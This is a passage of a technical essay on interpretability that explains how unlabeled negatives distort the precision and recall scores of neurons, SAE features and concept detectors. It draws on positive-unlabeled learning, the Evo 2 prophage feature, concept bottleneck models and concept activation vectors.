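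Lindsey and colleagues conclude that most of the other regions are real mobile elements rather than random errors. Mobile elements are stretches of DNA that can move between genomes, and these ones resemble prophages in their composition. A model that responds to them may have learned a concept broader than "prophage", much like the two features that responded to barrels in general.

Lindsey and colleagues infer from the 22 likely phages that their benchmark's scores are conservative. But they reviewed only flagged regions, so this check is also one-sided. If the genomes contain unlabeled prophages that every model missed, the measured recall is too high, and the overall scores could be too.

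### The Evo 2 prophage feature

The benchmark also tested a claim by the developers of Evo 2, a DNA language model trained on genomes from many kinds of organisms. They had trained an SAE on the model and reported that one feature, f/19746, was associated with prophages across bacteria and archaea. Lindsey and colleagues computed the feature's activations on all 80 genomes. In some genomes it was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere, but in others it had a noisy baseline or was active in scattered places unrelated to any known prophage.

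Grouping the feature's activations into regions gave an average Matthews correlation coefficient (the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no columns) of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature works well in some genomes and badly in others, so the average could give the false impression that it is moderately good in all of them. The grouping method also adjusts for each genome's baseline, which can hide some of the noise. It raised the classifier's score from 0.44 to 0.68, so the feature would probably also do worse with a single activation cut-off for every genome.

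Lindsey and colleagues suggest two explanations. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or it may spread the prophage signal over several features, including f/19746. Missing labels could also contribute, because the reference databases overrepresent viruses that infect common human pathogens. In a less-studied species, an activation on a real but unknown prophage would look like noise.

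The hand review suggests that this isn't the main cause. If each of the 22 likely phages is one missing prophage, the annotations cover 386 of 408, or 95 percent. Including the 92 possible ones lowers coverage to 77 percent. Gaps of that size could lower the average score, but they wouldn't produce a noisy baseline across a whole genome. They could still matter in particular species if the missing prophages are concentrated there. Reviewing a random sample of f/19746's unlabeled activations for each species, along with stretches where it is inactive, would show which errors come from the feature and which from the annotations.

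## Positive-unlabeled learning: from transport proteins to concept scores

Biologists had to deal with missing labels in protein databases long before anyone compared those databases with neural network features. The Transport Classification Database (TCDB) is a specialist collection of proteins that carry substances or signals across cell membranes. Its curators wanted to find more such proteins in Swiss-Prot. They had thousands of proteins that belonged in TCDB, but no list of proteins that didn't. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) showed how to train a classifier from such data, given an assumption about which positives received labels. Under the same assumption, a researcher can correct a neural network unit's precision for missing labels, but if the assumption is wrong, the correction can give a bad unit a perfect score.

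### Finding transport proteins without negatives

Elkan and Noto used 2,453 TCDB records as labeled positives and 4,906 random Swiss-Prot records from outside TCDB as unlabeled examples. In earlier work, Elkan's group had checked the unlabeled records by hand and found 348 positives. Elkan and Noto withheld these results from the classifiers meant to learn without them, then used the results to score those classifiers.

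They trained a linear support vector machine in four ways. The last column gives the number of training runs each method required.

| Method | F1 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete labels | 0.947 | 1 |
| Unlabeled records as negatives, output rescaled | 0.931 | 1 |
| Each unlabeled record as part positive, part negative | 0.942 | 2 |
| Best earlier method, with error penalties tuned by search | 0.928 | 621 |

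The part-positive method performed very close to training on complete labels. If an expert is willing to look through 100 false positives, this method misses 7.6 percent of the true positives, compared with 9.6 percent for the earlier method.

### From "labeled" to "positive"

The methods in the second and third rows start with a classifier that learns to tell labeled records from unlabeled ones. For a record x, its output estimates P(labeled | x), the probability that a record like x has a label. Only positives have labels, so this probability is a product:

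P(labeled | x) = P(positive | x) × P(labeled | positive, x)

If labels are selected completely at random, the last factor is the labeling frequency c for every positive:

P(labeled | x) = c × P(positive | x)

Dividing the output by c therefore gives the probability that x is positive. With c = 0.5, an output of 0.4 means the record has a 0.8 chance of being positive. The division doesn't change the order of the records, so someone who only wants a ranked list can skip it.

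A probability of 0.8 is too high for a record known to be unlabeled, because the missing label is weak evidence that the record is negative. Elkan and Noto derive the probability for such a record as (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's output, which gives 1 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 here. Their part-positive method uses two copies of the record in a new round of training, one positive with weight 0.67 and one negative with weight 0.33.

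To estimate c, they hold back some labeled positives and average the classifier's output on them. If a record is unmistakably positive, P(positive | x) is 1 and the output should equal c. On artificial data with a true c of 0.2, twenty held-back positives gave an estimate of 0.193. On the protein records, every estimate was within 0.15 percent of the correct value, 2,453/2,801 = 0.876.

This argument holds only if every labeled positive is unmistakable from x alone. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call this unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. Suppose c is 0.5 and half of the labeled positives have only a 0.6 probability of being positive given x. The average output is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and taking this for c overestimates the number of positives by a quarter. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*,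 Bekker and Davis (2018) compared nine ways of estimating the class prior on 11 datasets with known answers. Elkan and Noto's method was off by 0.27 on average, while Bekker and Davis's own method, the best of the nine, was off by 0.08.

TCDB's labels were also probably not selected completely at random. Das, Saier and Elkan (2007) write in *Finding Transport Proteins in a General Protein Database* that TCDB is meant to be representative rather than comprehensive, so its curators look for novel proteins and leave out most transport proteins. A protein that closely resembles an existing entry is presumably less likely to be added. The estimate of c was still right, perhaps because the records of novel and familiar transport proteins use much the same words.

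The value 0.876 is also a poor measure of how complete TCDB is, because it depends on how many Swiss-Prot records the experiment included. With twice as many records, we would expect about 696 hidden positives, and c would be 2,453/3,149 = 0.78.

### An error rate without negatives

Rescaling a classifier's output works only if the output is an accurate probability. Another approach is to estimate the error rate itself from positives and unlabeled inputs, and then train the classifier to minimize it. Kiryo and colleagues start from an existing formula of this kind, the unbiased PU risk:

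R = π E₊[ℓ(x, present)] + E[ℓ(x, present or absent → absent)] − π E₊[ℓ(x, absent)]

Here π is the class prior, E₊ is the average over positives, E is the average over all inputs, and ℓ is the loss (penalty) for the classifier's answer when the second entry is the right answer. The arrow in the middle term means that the formula treats every input as "absent", even when the concept is present. This wrongly penalizes the classifier for detecting true positives, so the last term subtracts those penalties.

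We can treat the unit from the example with 10,000 inputs as the classifier. It is active on 1,000 inputs, including 900 of the 1,000 that contain the concept. Annotators marked a random 500 of the inputs that contain the concept. With a penalty of 1 per mistake, the first term, for the positives the unit misses, is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The middle term is 0.10, the share of all inputs on which the unit is active. The last term is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The total is 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.02, which matches the true 200 errors in 10,000 inputs, although the calculation used no negative labels.

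This estimate can be negative, even though a true error rate can't. Suppose a very flexible network memorizes the 500 labeled positives and outputs "absent" for everything else. The first term is 0, the middle term is 0.05, and the last term is 0.10 × 1.00, because the network detects every labeled positive. The estimate is therefore −0.05, while the true error rate is +0.05. Training on this estimate rewards the network for memorizing.

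Kiryo and colleagues fix this by replacing the difference between the last two terms with 0 whenever it is negative. The difference estimates the penalty on true negatives, which can't be below 0. They tested this by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits with 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. With the original formula, the error on new images fell at first and then rose as the network overfitted. With the fix, the error stayed low and ended below that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 verified negatives.

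A negative estimate can also come from using the wrong set of inputs. The middle term should be computed on all 10,000 inputs, but a researcher might use only the 9,500 without labels. The unit is active on 550 of those, a fraction of 0.058, and subtracting 0.09 gives −0.032. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many published comparisons make this mistake. Removing the labeled positives leaves a set in which the concept is rarer, so methods designed for the full mixture do worse than they should. Putting the positives back raised the unbiased method's accuracy on one set of small photos from 80.2 to 85.9 percent.

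### Correcting a unit's scores

Scoring a unit is simpler than training a classifier, because the unit already exists. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give formulas for correcting the scores of any yes-or-no detector. If labels are selected completely at random, recall needs no correction and is still 450/500 = 0.90. Precision follows from recall and the class prior:

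precision = π × recall / (share of inputs that activate the unit) = 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.10 = 0.90

This is the same as dividing the closed-world precision by c, which gives 0.45/0.5 = 0.90. We can also divide the other labeled counts by c, so the 450 labeled inputs that activate the unit represent 900 positives, and the 50 that do not activate it represent 100. The remaining 100 active inputs must be false alarms. These counts give the correct IoU of 0.82 and F1 of 0.90, and we could also use them to compute correlation.

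If AUC compares labeled positives with all inputs, subtracting π/2 and then dividing by 1 − π gives the AUC for positives against true negatives. In the example, 0.90 becomes (0.90 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.94.

Wrong positive labels require a further correction. If 5 percent of the positive labels in the example were wrong, the formulas of Jain and colleagues would give about 0.95 for both recall and precision instead of 0.90. Some of the labeled inputs that the unit did not respond to would not contain the concept. This correction requires estimates of both the class prior and the share of wrong labels.

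One useful comparison between units doesn't need c. The survey by Bekker and Davis describes a score equal to recall squared divided by the share of inputs that activate the unit, which works out to precision times recall, divided by the class prior. All units have the same prior for a given concept, so the score ranks them by precision times recall. The unit in the example scores 0.81/0.10 = 8.1. A unit that is active on 2,000 inputs and has a recall of 0.95 scores 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, so it is a worse detector for this concept.

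The shortcut doesn't work for choosing between concepts. For a single unit, the share of active inputs is fixed, so the score depends only on recall. A unit that responds to all pets has a recall of 1.00 for both "pet" and "dog", so the score can't separate them. A researcher needs the labeling frequency of each concept to do that.

### Why the labels don't determine c

Five percent of the inputs in the example have a label, so c = 0.05/π. Knowing either c or the class prior π gives the other, but the label column contains neither. The table shows how precision changes with the researcher's guess.

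| Assumed c | Implied number of positives | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 500 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 667 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 833 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 1,111 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 1,250 | 1.13 |

The last row is impossible, so the counts rule out any c below 0.45. Any value from 0.45 to 1 remains possible, so precision could be anything from 0.45 to 1.00. A researcher who takes c to be 0.45 instead of 0.50 will conclude that the unit produces no false positives.

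Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the inputs themselves. Bekker and Davis list several in order of strength. The strongest is that positives and negatives don't overlap, so anything resembling a labeled positive is also positive. A weaker assumption is that some recognizable group of inputs contains only positives. The labeled share of that group then estimates c. For example, in a collection of web pages, any page with a "buy" button is commercial, so we could estimate c as the share of those pages labeled "commercial".

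The weakest assumption on the list is that the negatives contain no hidden group that looks just like the positives. Nobody could distinguish such a group from positives that annotators missed.

Even a group that contains only positives can give a wrong estimate of c. Photos from a dog show all contain dogs, but annotators probably tag a dog more reliably when it is the subject of the picture than when it is in the background. The share of tagged photos would then be higher than c for dogs in general, and the corrected precision would be too low.

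Training tolerates errors in the class prior better than scoring does. Kiryo and colleagues gave their method priors up to 20 percent too low or too high. Underestimates did more harm, and on one image dataset a prior 20 percent too high gave the best result, apparently because it made overfitting less likely. A precision score is proportional to the assumed prior, so a 20 percent error changes a score of 0.90 to 0.72 or to an impossible 1.08.

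Rare concepts make this harder. The best prior estimator's average error of 0.08 is nearly as large as the prior of 0.10 in the example, and 80 times the prior of an ImageNet class. Most of the datasets in that comparison had priors between 0.35 and 0.76, so the errors might be smaller for rare concepts, but they would have to be far smaller to be useful.

### When annotators mark the typical cases

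So far, the labeled positives have been a random half. Suppose instead that annotators label the 500 most typical cases, and the unit is active on 490 of them but only 410 of the other 500 positives. Its true precision and recall are still 0.90. Suppose also that the researcher knows c is exactly 0.5. The table shows the corrected scores for three ways of choosing the labels.

| Positives that annotators mark | Labeled inputs that activate the unit | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
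|---|---|---|---|
| Random 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 500 most typical | 490 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 500 least typical | 410 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With the typical cases, labeled precision is 490/1,000 = 0.49, and dividing by 0.5 gives an estimated precision of 0.98. The precision formula uses the estimated recall, so both estimates are too high by the same factor, and comparing them will not reveal the problem. Curators who prefer unusual cases, as TCDB's seem to, could make both estimates too low.

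The error is small here only because the unit is good. Suppose another unit is also active on 1,000 inputs, but only 500 of them contain the concept, and its true precision and recall are both 0.50. If annotators marked exactly the 500 positives it detects, its labeled precision is 0.50 and its recall on labeled positives is 1.00. Dividing by c then raises its precision to 1.00, although the closed-world value of 0.50 was already correct.

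This is an extreme case, but the direction of the bias is realistic. Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020) argue in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* that people tend to annotate the examples they feel confident about, and that the size of an object in a picture affects whether they label it. A network is also likely to recognize large, clear objects more easily.

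### Labels that depend on what the input looks like

The weaker selected-at-random assumption allows for such preferences. The chance that a positive gets a label can depend on its visible attributes, such as size or brightness. Bekker and Davis call this chance the propensity score, e(x). Despite the name "selected at random", the selection can be heavily biased, because the assumption only requires that two positives with the same attributes have the same chance of being labeled.

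If the propensity scores are known, we can correct for the bias by counting each labeled positive 1/e(x) times. Suppose the 1,000 positives are 500 large dogs and 500 small ones, and annotators label 80 percent of the large dogs and 20 percent of the small ones. The unit is active on 490 large and 410 small dogs. Among the 500 labeled dogs, it is active on about 392 large and 82 small ones, so the uncorrected recall is 474/500 = 0.95. Weighting gives 392/0.8 + 82/0.2 = 900 detected dogs out of 1,000, so the corrected recall is 0.90, which matches the true recall. Precision is also 900/1,000 = 0.90.

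The weights can't correct for positives that have no chance of being labeled. When annotators mark only the 500 most typical cases, the other positives have a propensity score of 0, and no labeled input can represent them.

The propensity scores are rarely known, and estimating them has the same ambiguity as before. An output of 0.4 for P(labeled | x) could describe an obvious positive with a 40 percent chance of a label, or an input that is only 50 percent likely to be positive but would get a label 80 percent of the time if it were. Shajarisales and colleagues note that without constraints on how people annotate, many solutions fit the data equally well, so they assume that the chance of a label changes more smoothly with the attributes than the chance of being positive does.

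Bekker and Davis instead require the researcher to know which few attributes influence the annotators. Their method alternates between estimating which inputs are positive and estimating how labeling depends on those attributes. They tested it on 12 classification tasks built from newsgroup posts, where the presence of three particular words changed a positive's chance of being labeled from 12.5 to 73 percent.

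| Method | Mean F1 over the 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete labels | 0.74 |
| True propensity scores known | 0.69 |
| Propensity scores estimated | 0.69 |
| Selected completely at random, true c known | 0.65 |
| Selected completely at random, c estimated | 0.60 |

Estimated propensity scores worked as well as the true ones. Wrongly assuming random selection lowered F1 by about 0.09, and knowing the true c recovered only about half of that. But the method was given the three words that influenced labeling. For photos, someone would have to know that annotators respond to size rather than, say, sharpness.

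### What recent benchmarks and bounds add

Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU algorithms on two image datasets and two smaller ones and found that none was best overall. Some of the early, simple methods did well. They also found that many published methods are tuned on a validation set that contains verified negatives, although PU learning is meant to work without them.

On one image task, the accuracy of a method called Holistic-PU fell from 82 percent to 50 percent when its settings were chosen using only positives and unlabeled images instead of the true labels. A classifier that calls every image positive also gets 50 percent on this task. Most other methods lost only a few points. To choose settings without negatives, Wang and colleagues recommend either an estimate of accuracy, which requires the class prior, or AUC with unlabeled inputs treated as negatives, which doesn't.

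*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) studies how much data PU learning needs. Suppose labels are selected completely at random. If the class prior is known, a learner with enough data can get arbitrarily close to the best classifier of a given type, but halving the remaining gap takes roughly four times as many positives and unlabeled inputs. If a perfect classifier of that type exists, the learner doesn't need the prior, and halving the error takes only about twice as much data.

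If the class prior π (the fraction of inputs that contain the concept) is unknown and no classifier is perfect, more data doesn't solve the problem. For a concept present in less than half of inputs, the best possible guarantee in general is an error rate close to (1 − π)/π times that of the best classifier. At π = 0.10 this factor is 9, so if the best classifier is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, the guarantee is an error rate of about 18 percent, which is worse than the 10 percent error of always answering "absent". At π = 0.001 the factor is 999. These are worst cases, and the error on real data may be much lower, but they show how important it is to know the class prior for rare concepts.

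Biased labels also increase the amount of data needed. When a perfect classifier exists, the required number of labeled positives grows as the most underrepresented kind of positive becomes rarer among them. In the dog example, small dogs make up half of the positives but a fifth of the labeled positives. They are underrepresented by a factor of 2.5, so the bound on the number of labeled positives needed rises by about the same factor.

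### PU estimates for neurons and features

There appears to be no published PU estimator for the concept labels of neurons or SAE features. The corrections above apply to any yes-or-no detector, so researchers could in principle use them on units. In related work, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points and examines how well the set a unit picks out aligns with the human-defined set. In these terms, missing labels would shrink the human-defined set, and a PU estimator would estimate its original size.

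PU methods need some labeled positives to estimate recall, so they can't help with a feature that matches no label. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that 41 to 55 percent of the features in models trained on the gene activity of single cells had no match in databases of gene functions. At least 95 percent of these unmatched features were active together with matched ones. However, nearly all features fell into 6 to 12 groups, so sharing a group with a matched feature was almost unavoidable. The shared activity is evidence that the unmatched features aren't noise, but it doesn't identify the concepts they represent.

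The strongest argument for PU estimates is that they scale to many features. Elkan and Noto's labeling frequency c depends on the concept, not the unit, so one good estimate would work for every feature compared with that concept. *InterPLM* matched 10,240 features per layer with 433 protein concepts. Checking even ten proteins for each feature-concept pair would take over 44 million checks per layer, while PU estimation needs only 433 labeling frequencies.

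For a single important unit, checking the unlabeled inputs that activate it is better than estimating c. In the example, checking a random 500 of the 9,500 unlabeled inputs to estimate c would find about 26 positives, and the corrected precision could be from about 0.73 to the maximum of 1.00. Checking 100 of the 550 unlabeled inputs that activate the unit would find the concept in about 82. This takes a fifth as many checks and gives a precision of 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.82 = 0.90, plus or minus 0.04.

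The direct check also doesn't depend on how annotators chose which positives to label. For the bad unit whose detections all had labels, the 100 checks would find no more positives, and its precision would stay at the correct 0.50 instead of rising to 1.00. Its recall would still look perfect, as with the one-sided checks of protein features.

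## Training concept detectors when the negatives were never checked

In the examples so far, the unit existed before anyone compared it with labels, so a missing label could distort its score but not the unit itself. When developers train a unit to detect a named concept, the labels also shape what it responds to, and correcting its score afterwards doesn't undo what it learned from false negatives.

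A concept bottleneck model has one unit for each concept on a list, such as "striped fur" or "a handle". An image network turns a picture into features, and a concept layer turns those features into one number per concept. The model then chooses a class, such as "tiger", from those numbers alone. A reader can see which concepts led to a prediction, but this is only informative if the "striped fur" unit responds to striped fur. Training the layer therefore requires many concept labels. Labeling all 1.28 million ImageNet training images for each of 4,751 concepts would take about six billion judgments.

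### Zero targets and masking

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used OWLv2, a model that searches a picture for objects described in words, to get labels at this scale. A language model first listed concepts for each class. The detector then checked each training image only for the concepts listed for its class. For a fire engine, these might include "ladder" and "siren" but not "tree", even if a tree is clearly visible. On a smaller dataset, the same procedure produced about 17 concepts per class. If the number were similar here, the detector would check less than 0.4 percent of the 4,751 concepts for each image.

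In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues made the closed-world assumption, giving every unqueried concept a target of 0. They then trained a second model with the same concepts and settings but masked the unqueried concepts in the concept part of the training loss.

| Unqueried concepts in training | Accuracy | Accuracy after removing unqueried units |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 0 | 81.91% | 86.46% |
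| Masked | 81.44% | 80.86% |

Accuracy differed by only 0.47 percentage points, but with masking, an average of 106 more unqueried units per image had an activation above 0.5.

Classification accuracy can stay high even when unchecked negatives make a concept detector worse, because choosing the right class only requires the concept scores to differ between classes. Suppose "wheel" is listed as a concept for fire engines and bicycles but not for golf balls, and some golf ball photos show a cart. If the training target for "wheel" is zero in those photos, the "wheel" unit learns to stay inactive on the cart's wheels. The unit becomes a worse wheel detector but still helps tell fire engines from golf balls. Positive-unlabeled learning can't fix this, because wheels in golf ball photos could never be labeled.

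With masking, the concept loss no longer penalizes the unit for responding to the cart, but it doesn't penalize a response to the golf ball either. Most images of fire engines and bicycles show wheels, so the unit gets few negatives to keep it from activating on every image. The classification loss still affects the masked units and can push them toward anything that separates the classes. The 106 extra activations could therefore be correct detections, false alarms or a mixture.

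### Removing units gives away the class

Shi and colleagues tested how much the predictions depended on unqueried units by removing those units. In the masked model, this changed 30.63 percent of predictions but lowered accuracy by only 0.58 points, because newly correct predictions nearly offset the new errors. The model was originally wrong on 18.56 percent of images, so even if all of those predictions changed, at least another 12.07 percent must have gone from right to wrong. Since accuracy fell by 0.58 points, at least 11.49 percent must have gone from wrong to right.

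In the model with zero targets, removal raised accuracy to 86.46 percent. This gain can't be used in practice, because choosing which units to remove requires knowing the class. If the model scores fire engine and school bus about equally for a photo, keeping only the units on the fire engine's list removes most of the evidence for a bus. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the removal as a diagnostic rather than a way of making predictions. The masked model got slightly worse even though its removal also used the class, which suggests that its unqueried units carried a good deal of useful evidence.

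A similar hint may have helped in another of their experiments. Increasing the activations of units whose concepts had a positive label raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.74 to 87.06 percent. When they shuffled which units the labels referred to, accuracy was 81.08 percent, and they conclude that the benefit depends on the units matching their names. But if the test labels also came from class-specific queries, every positive label is for a concept on the true class's list, and shuffling removes that hint as well as the match between units and names. A better control would increase the activations of units for concepts chosen at random from the true class's list, whether or not the image shows those concepts.

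### What the audit of 453 pairs can show

Human raters checked 453 image-concept pairs from 151 images. They judged the concept present in 90.7 percent of the pairs that the detector had labeled positive, and in 72.9 percent of the sampled pairs in which an unqueried concept had a high activation. A target of 0 would have been wrong for most of those unqueried pairs. Shi and colleagues recommend masking when concept labels are incomplete.

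The 72.9 percent figure is close to a precision, so it doesn't give the share of all unqueried concepts that were present. Suppose an image has 4,700 unqueried concepts, of which 100 have high activations and 73 of those are present. If one in 1,000 of the other 4,600 is also present, the image contains about 78 of the unqueried concepts, or 1.7 percent. If one in 50 is present, it contains 165, or 3.5 percent. The high activations would cover 94 percent of the unqueried concepts that are present in the first case but only 44 percent in the second. As with the protein features, only a random sample of pairs with low activations would show which case is closer to the truth.

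Masking also doesn't correct wrong labels on concepts the detector did check. Shi and colleagues tested OWLv2 on 236 pairs of phrases about activities, relations and scenes. Each pair had a correct phrase and a false one with the same objects, such as "dog resting beside a frisbee" for a picture of a dog jumping to catch it. OWLv2 accepted 97.03 percent of the false phrases. GPT-4o accepted 19.49 percent, but it had also written the phrases, which may have made the task easier. For concepts like these, a positive label from OWLv2 mostly means that the picture contains the objects in the phrase.

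### Checking a sample of images for every concept

Class-specific queries can make concept names almost irrelevant. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) took an earlier model that used such queries and replaced its concepts with random words. The model still identified 200 bird species about as accurately as an ordinary network, using only one or two of these words per prediction. If a word can have positive labels only on images of one species, learning to detect the word is nearly the same as learning to detect the species. When they queried every concept on every image instead, accuracy dropped substantially for both random words and real concepts.

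Their method starts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which GPT-4.1 names. For each concept, they select up to 500 images that strongly activate the feature and an equal number that don't activate it. Half of the inactive images are random and half closely resemble the active ones. GPT-4.1 labels the concept as present or absent in each image, and the training loss skips all other images for that concept. Masking works much better here because every concept has checked negatives from many classes. The labels cost about $0.14 per concept, or $370 for the 2,648 concepts of the ImageNet model.

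With about five concepts per prediction, the bird model reached 73.70 percent accuracy, compared with 69.12 percent for the earlier model when every concept was queried on every image, and 76.67 percent for the original network. With ten or more concepts per prediction, however, random words did about as well as real concepts. So even without class-specific queries, good accuracy is weak evidence that the units match their names.

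The accuracy of the negatives also depends on GPT-4.1's judgment. De Santis and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels for bird attributes such as a rufous crown. GPT-4.1 agreed with 69 percent of the human labels when it labeled 25 images at once, as in the main method, and with 74 percent when it saw one image at a time. In a related test, it marked about 20 percent of ordinary negatives as positive. Some of these disagreements are probably human errors, because a single non-expert had labeled each attribute.

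Masking is also an option when the labels come from written records. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a model for analyzing tissue samples, uses concepts extracted from pathology reports and masks any concept that a report doesn't mention. However, pathologists may mention that a finding is absent mainly when it was a serious possibility. If so, the negatives left after masking would be unusually difficult, as in Open Images.

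### Copying labels from similar images

Developers can also fill in missing labels with a model's guesses, known as pseudo-labels, and train on those. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for images that had a class label but no concept labels. For each image, they found the most similar images with concept labels and averaged those labels, giving closer matches more weight. They made a second set of guesses by comparing each concept's learned representation with every location in the image. The training loss penalized disagreement between the two sets.

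The table compares their model, trained with concept labels on a tenth of the images, with a similar model trained with concept labels on all of them.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, 10% labeled | Concept accuracy, all labeled | Class accuracy, 10% labeled | Class accuracy, all labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90.88% | 96.39% | 67.67% | 79.82% |
| Animals | 96.48% | 95.91% | 89.77% | 87.00% |
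| White blood cells | 93.98% | 95.33% | 99.68% | 99.71% |
| Skin lesions | 73.67% | 77.15% | 70.09% | 75.85% |

These results are good for so few labels, although the 12-point loss in class accuracy on birds is considerable. The guesses based on image locations seem to contribute most to concept accuracy. When Hu and colleagues retrained without them on three of the datasets, concept accuracy fell by 10 to 33 points. Leaving out the labels copied from similar images lowered it by 3.6 points on skin lesions and 1.1 on blood cells, and made almost no difference on birds.

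In these experiments, an image had either all of its concept labels or none, so the labeled tenth included negatives as well as positives. If annotators had recorded only the concepts they noticed, copying their labels to other images would spread the omissions. In the bird dataset, about 600 labeled images supply labels for about 5,400 others. If each unlabeled image copied only its nearest neighbor, one overlooked brown wing would on average become ten missing labels. Averaging over several neighbors helps if the omissions are scattered, but not much if annotators tend to overlook brown wings in dark photos, because the nearest neighbors of a dark photo are probably dark too. If the test set had the same omissions, the model would score higher by reproducing them.

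A model that fills in labels from its own predictions can reinforce its errors in the same way. Cole and colleagues proposed a method that estimates each missing label during training. In *A patch-based architecture for multi-label classification from single label annotations*, Jouanneau, Bugeau and colleagues (2022) criticize this method for mostly strengthening whatever the model already predicts. They instead divide images into small patches and assume that each patch has at most one label, so evidence that a patch shows wood is also evidence that it doesn't show metal. This assumption is reasonable for materials but fails for overlapping concepts such as "cat" and "leg".

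### Random photos as negatives for concept vectors

Researchers can also train a detector for an existing network, using far fewer labels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect examples of a concept, such as photos of striped objects, and use random photos as negatives. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the concept examples. To see whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", they calculate the share of zebra photos for which moving the activations slightly along this vector would increase the network's zebra score.

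Some of the random photos used as negatives may also show stripes. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a set of 50 random photos has about a 5 percent chance of including an example. Common concepts are a bigger problem. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, train vectors for "male" and "female" on a dataset about people's incomes, drawing the random examples from the training data. For whichever sex is more common in the data, about half or more of the negatives are therefore people of that sex.

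The simplest kind of CAV is the average activation for the concept photos minus the average for the random photos, which makes the effect on direction easy to calculate. Let μ₊ be the average for the concept photos, μ₋ the average for photos without the concept, and π the share of random photos that contain it. If stripes look the same in both sets, the vector is

μ₊ − [πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋] = (1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)

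The unchecked positives make the vector shorter but don't change its direction, by the same reasoning that PU learning uses for unlabeled inputs. But researchers tend to collect clear close-ups, while a random photo might show a striped shirt in a crowd. If μ_b is the average for the random photos with stripes, the vector becomes

(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋) + π(μ₊ − μ_b)

The second term points from background stripes toward close-up stripes. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for stripes and one for close-ups. The average activation is (10, 4) for the collected photos, (10, 0) for random photos with stripes and (0, 0) for the other random photos. If none of the random photos show stripes, the vector is (10, 4), which is 22 degrees from the stripe direction because the collected photos are close-ups. If 20 percent show stripes, the vector is (8, 4) and the angle is 27 degrees. At 50 percent,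 the angle is 39 degrees.

The classifier's threshold can be wrong even when the direction is right. For an ideal classifier trained on n concept photos and N random ones, the odds that an unmistakably striped photo came from the concept set are n/(πN). With 50 photos in each set and π = 0.1, the odds are 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. Increasing the random set to 1,000 photos lowers the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would reject a clearly striped photo. The zebra test uses only the direction, but a classifier used as a detector should have its threshold set on photos that someone has checked.

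Kim and colleagues guard against chance results by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random photos. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This doesn't remove the bias from unchecked positives, because every random set contains, on average, the same share of them. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random photos, as the vector converges to a direction that depends on the pool they are drawn from. A larger sample therefore gives a more stable vector, but its direction can still be wrong.

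*Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) took the negatives for its image experiments from unrelated classes, which should make unchecked positives among them less common. Across image and text models, vectors trained with different negative sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 to 0.86 (angles of about 54 to 31 degrees). Vectors for the same concept from two image collections had similarities of only 0.15 to 0.5. The concept photos also differed between the collections, so the negatives may be only part of the reason.

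Researchers have tried several other ways to reduce the dependence on random negatives:

- Kim and colleagues also use other concepts as negatives, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped". The resulting vector represents stripes as opposed to dots or mesh, which is a narrower claim.
- A survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describes a study of abusive language that averaged the positive examples and used no negatives at all. The average also contains whatever all inputs have in common, so vectors for different concepts can look misleadingly similar.
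- *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes "pattern-CAVs", which kept the correct direction in two-dimensional tests when noise or the random seed changed, while vectors from a standard classifier drifted. Both groups in those tests had correct labels, so the results don't show how well the method copes with unchecked positives.

Checking the negatives is often practical here. One person could look through 1,000 random photos in about three hours, at ten seconds each, and remove those with stripes. Researchers could then draw all the random sets for that concept from the remaining photos. The checker would need to look for small stripes in the background as well as obvious ones, because the background examples are the ones that tilt the vector toward close-ups.

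## Explanations written from the strongest activations

Someone who trains a detector for stripes picks the concept first and then collects labels for it. With a language model's features, researchers usually start with the feature and then look for a concept that describes it. An SAE learns tens of thousands of unnamed features or more, and no dataset labels every passage of text for every concept they might represent. Researchers therefore give the passages that activate a feature most strongly to a second language model, the explainer, and ask it what the passages have in common. The answer, such as "mathematics" or "harmful requests", is a concept attribution based almost entirely on positive examples.

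### Where negatives enter the pipeline

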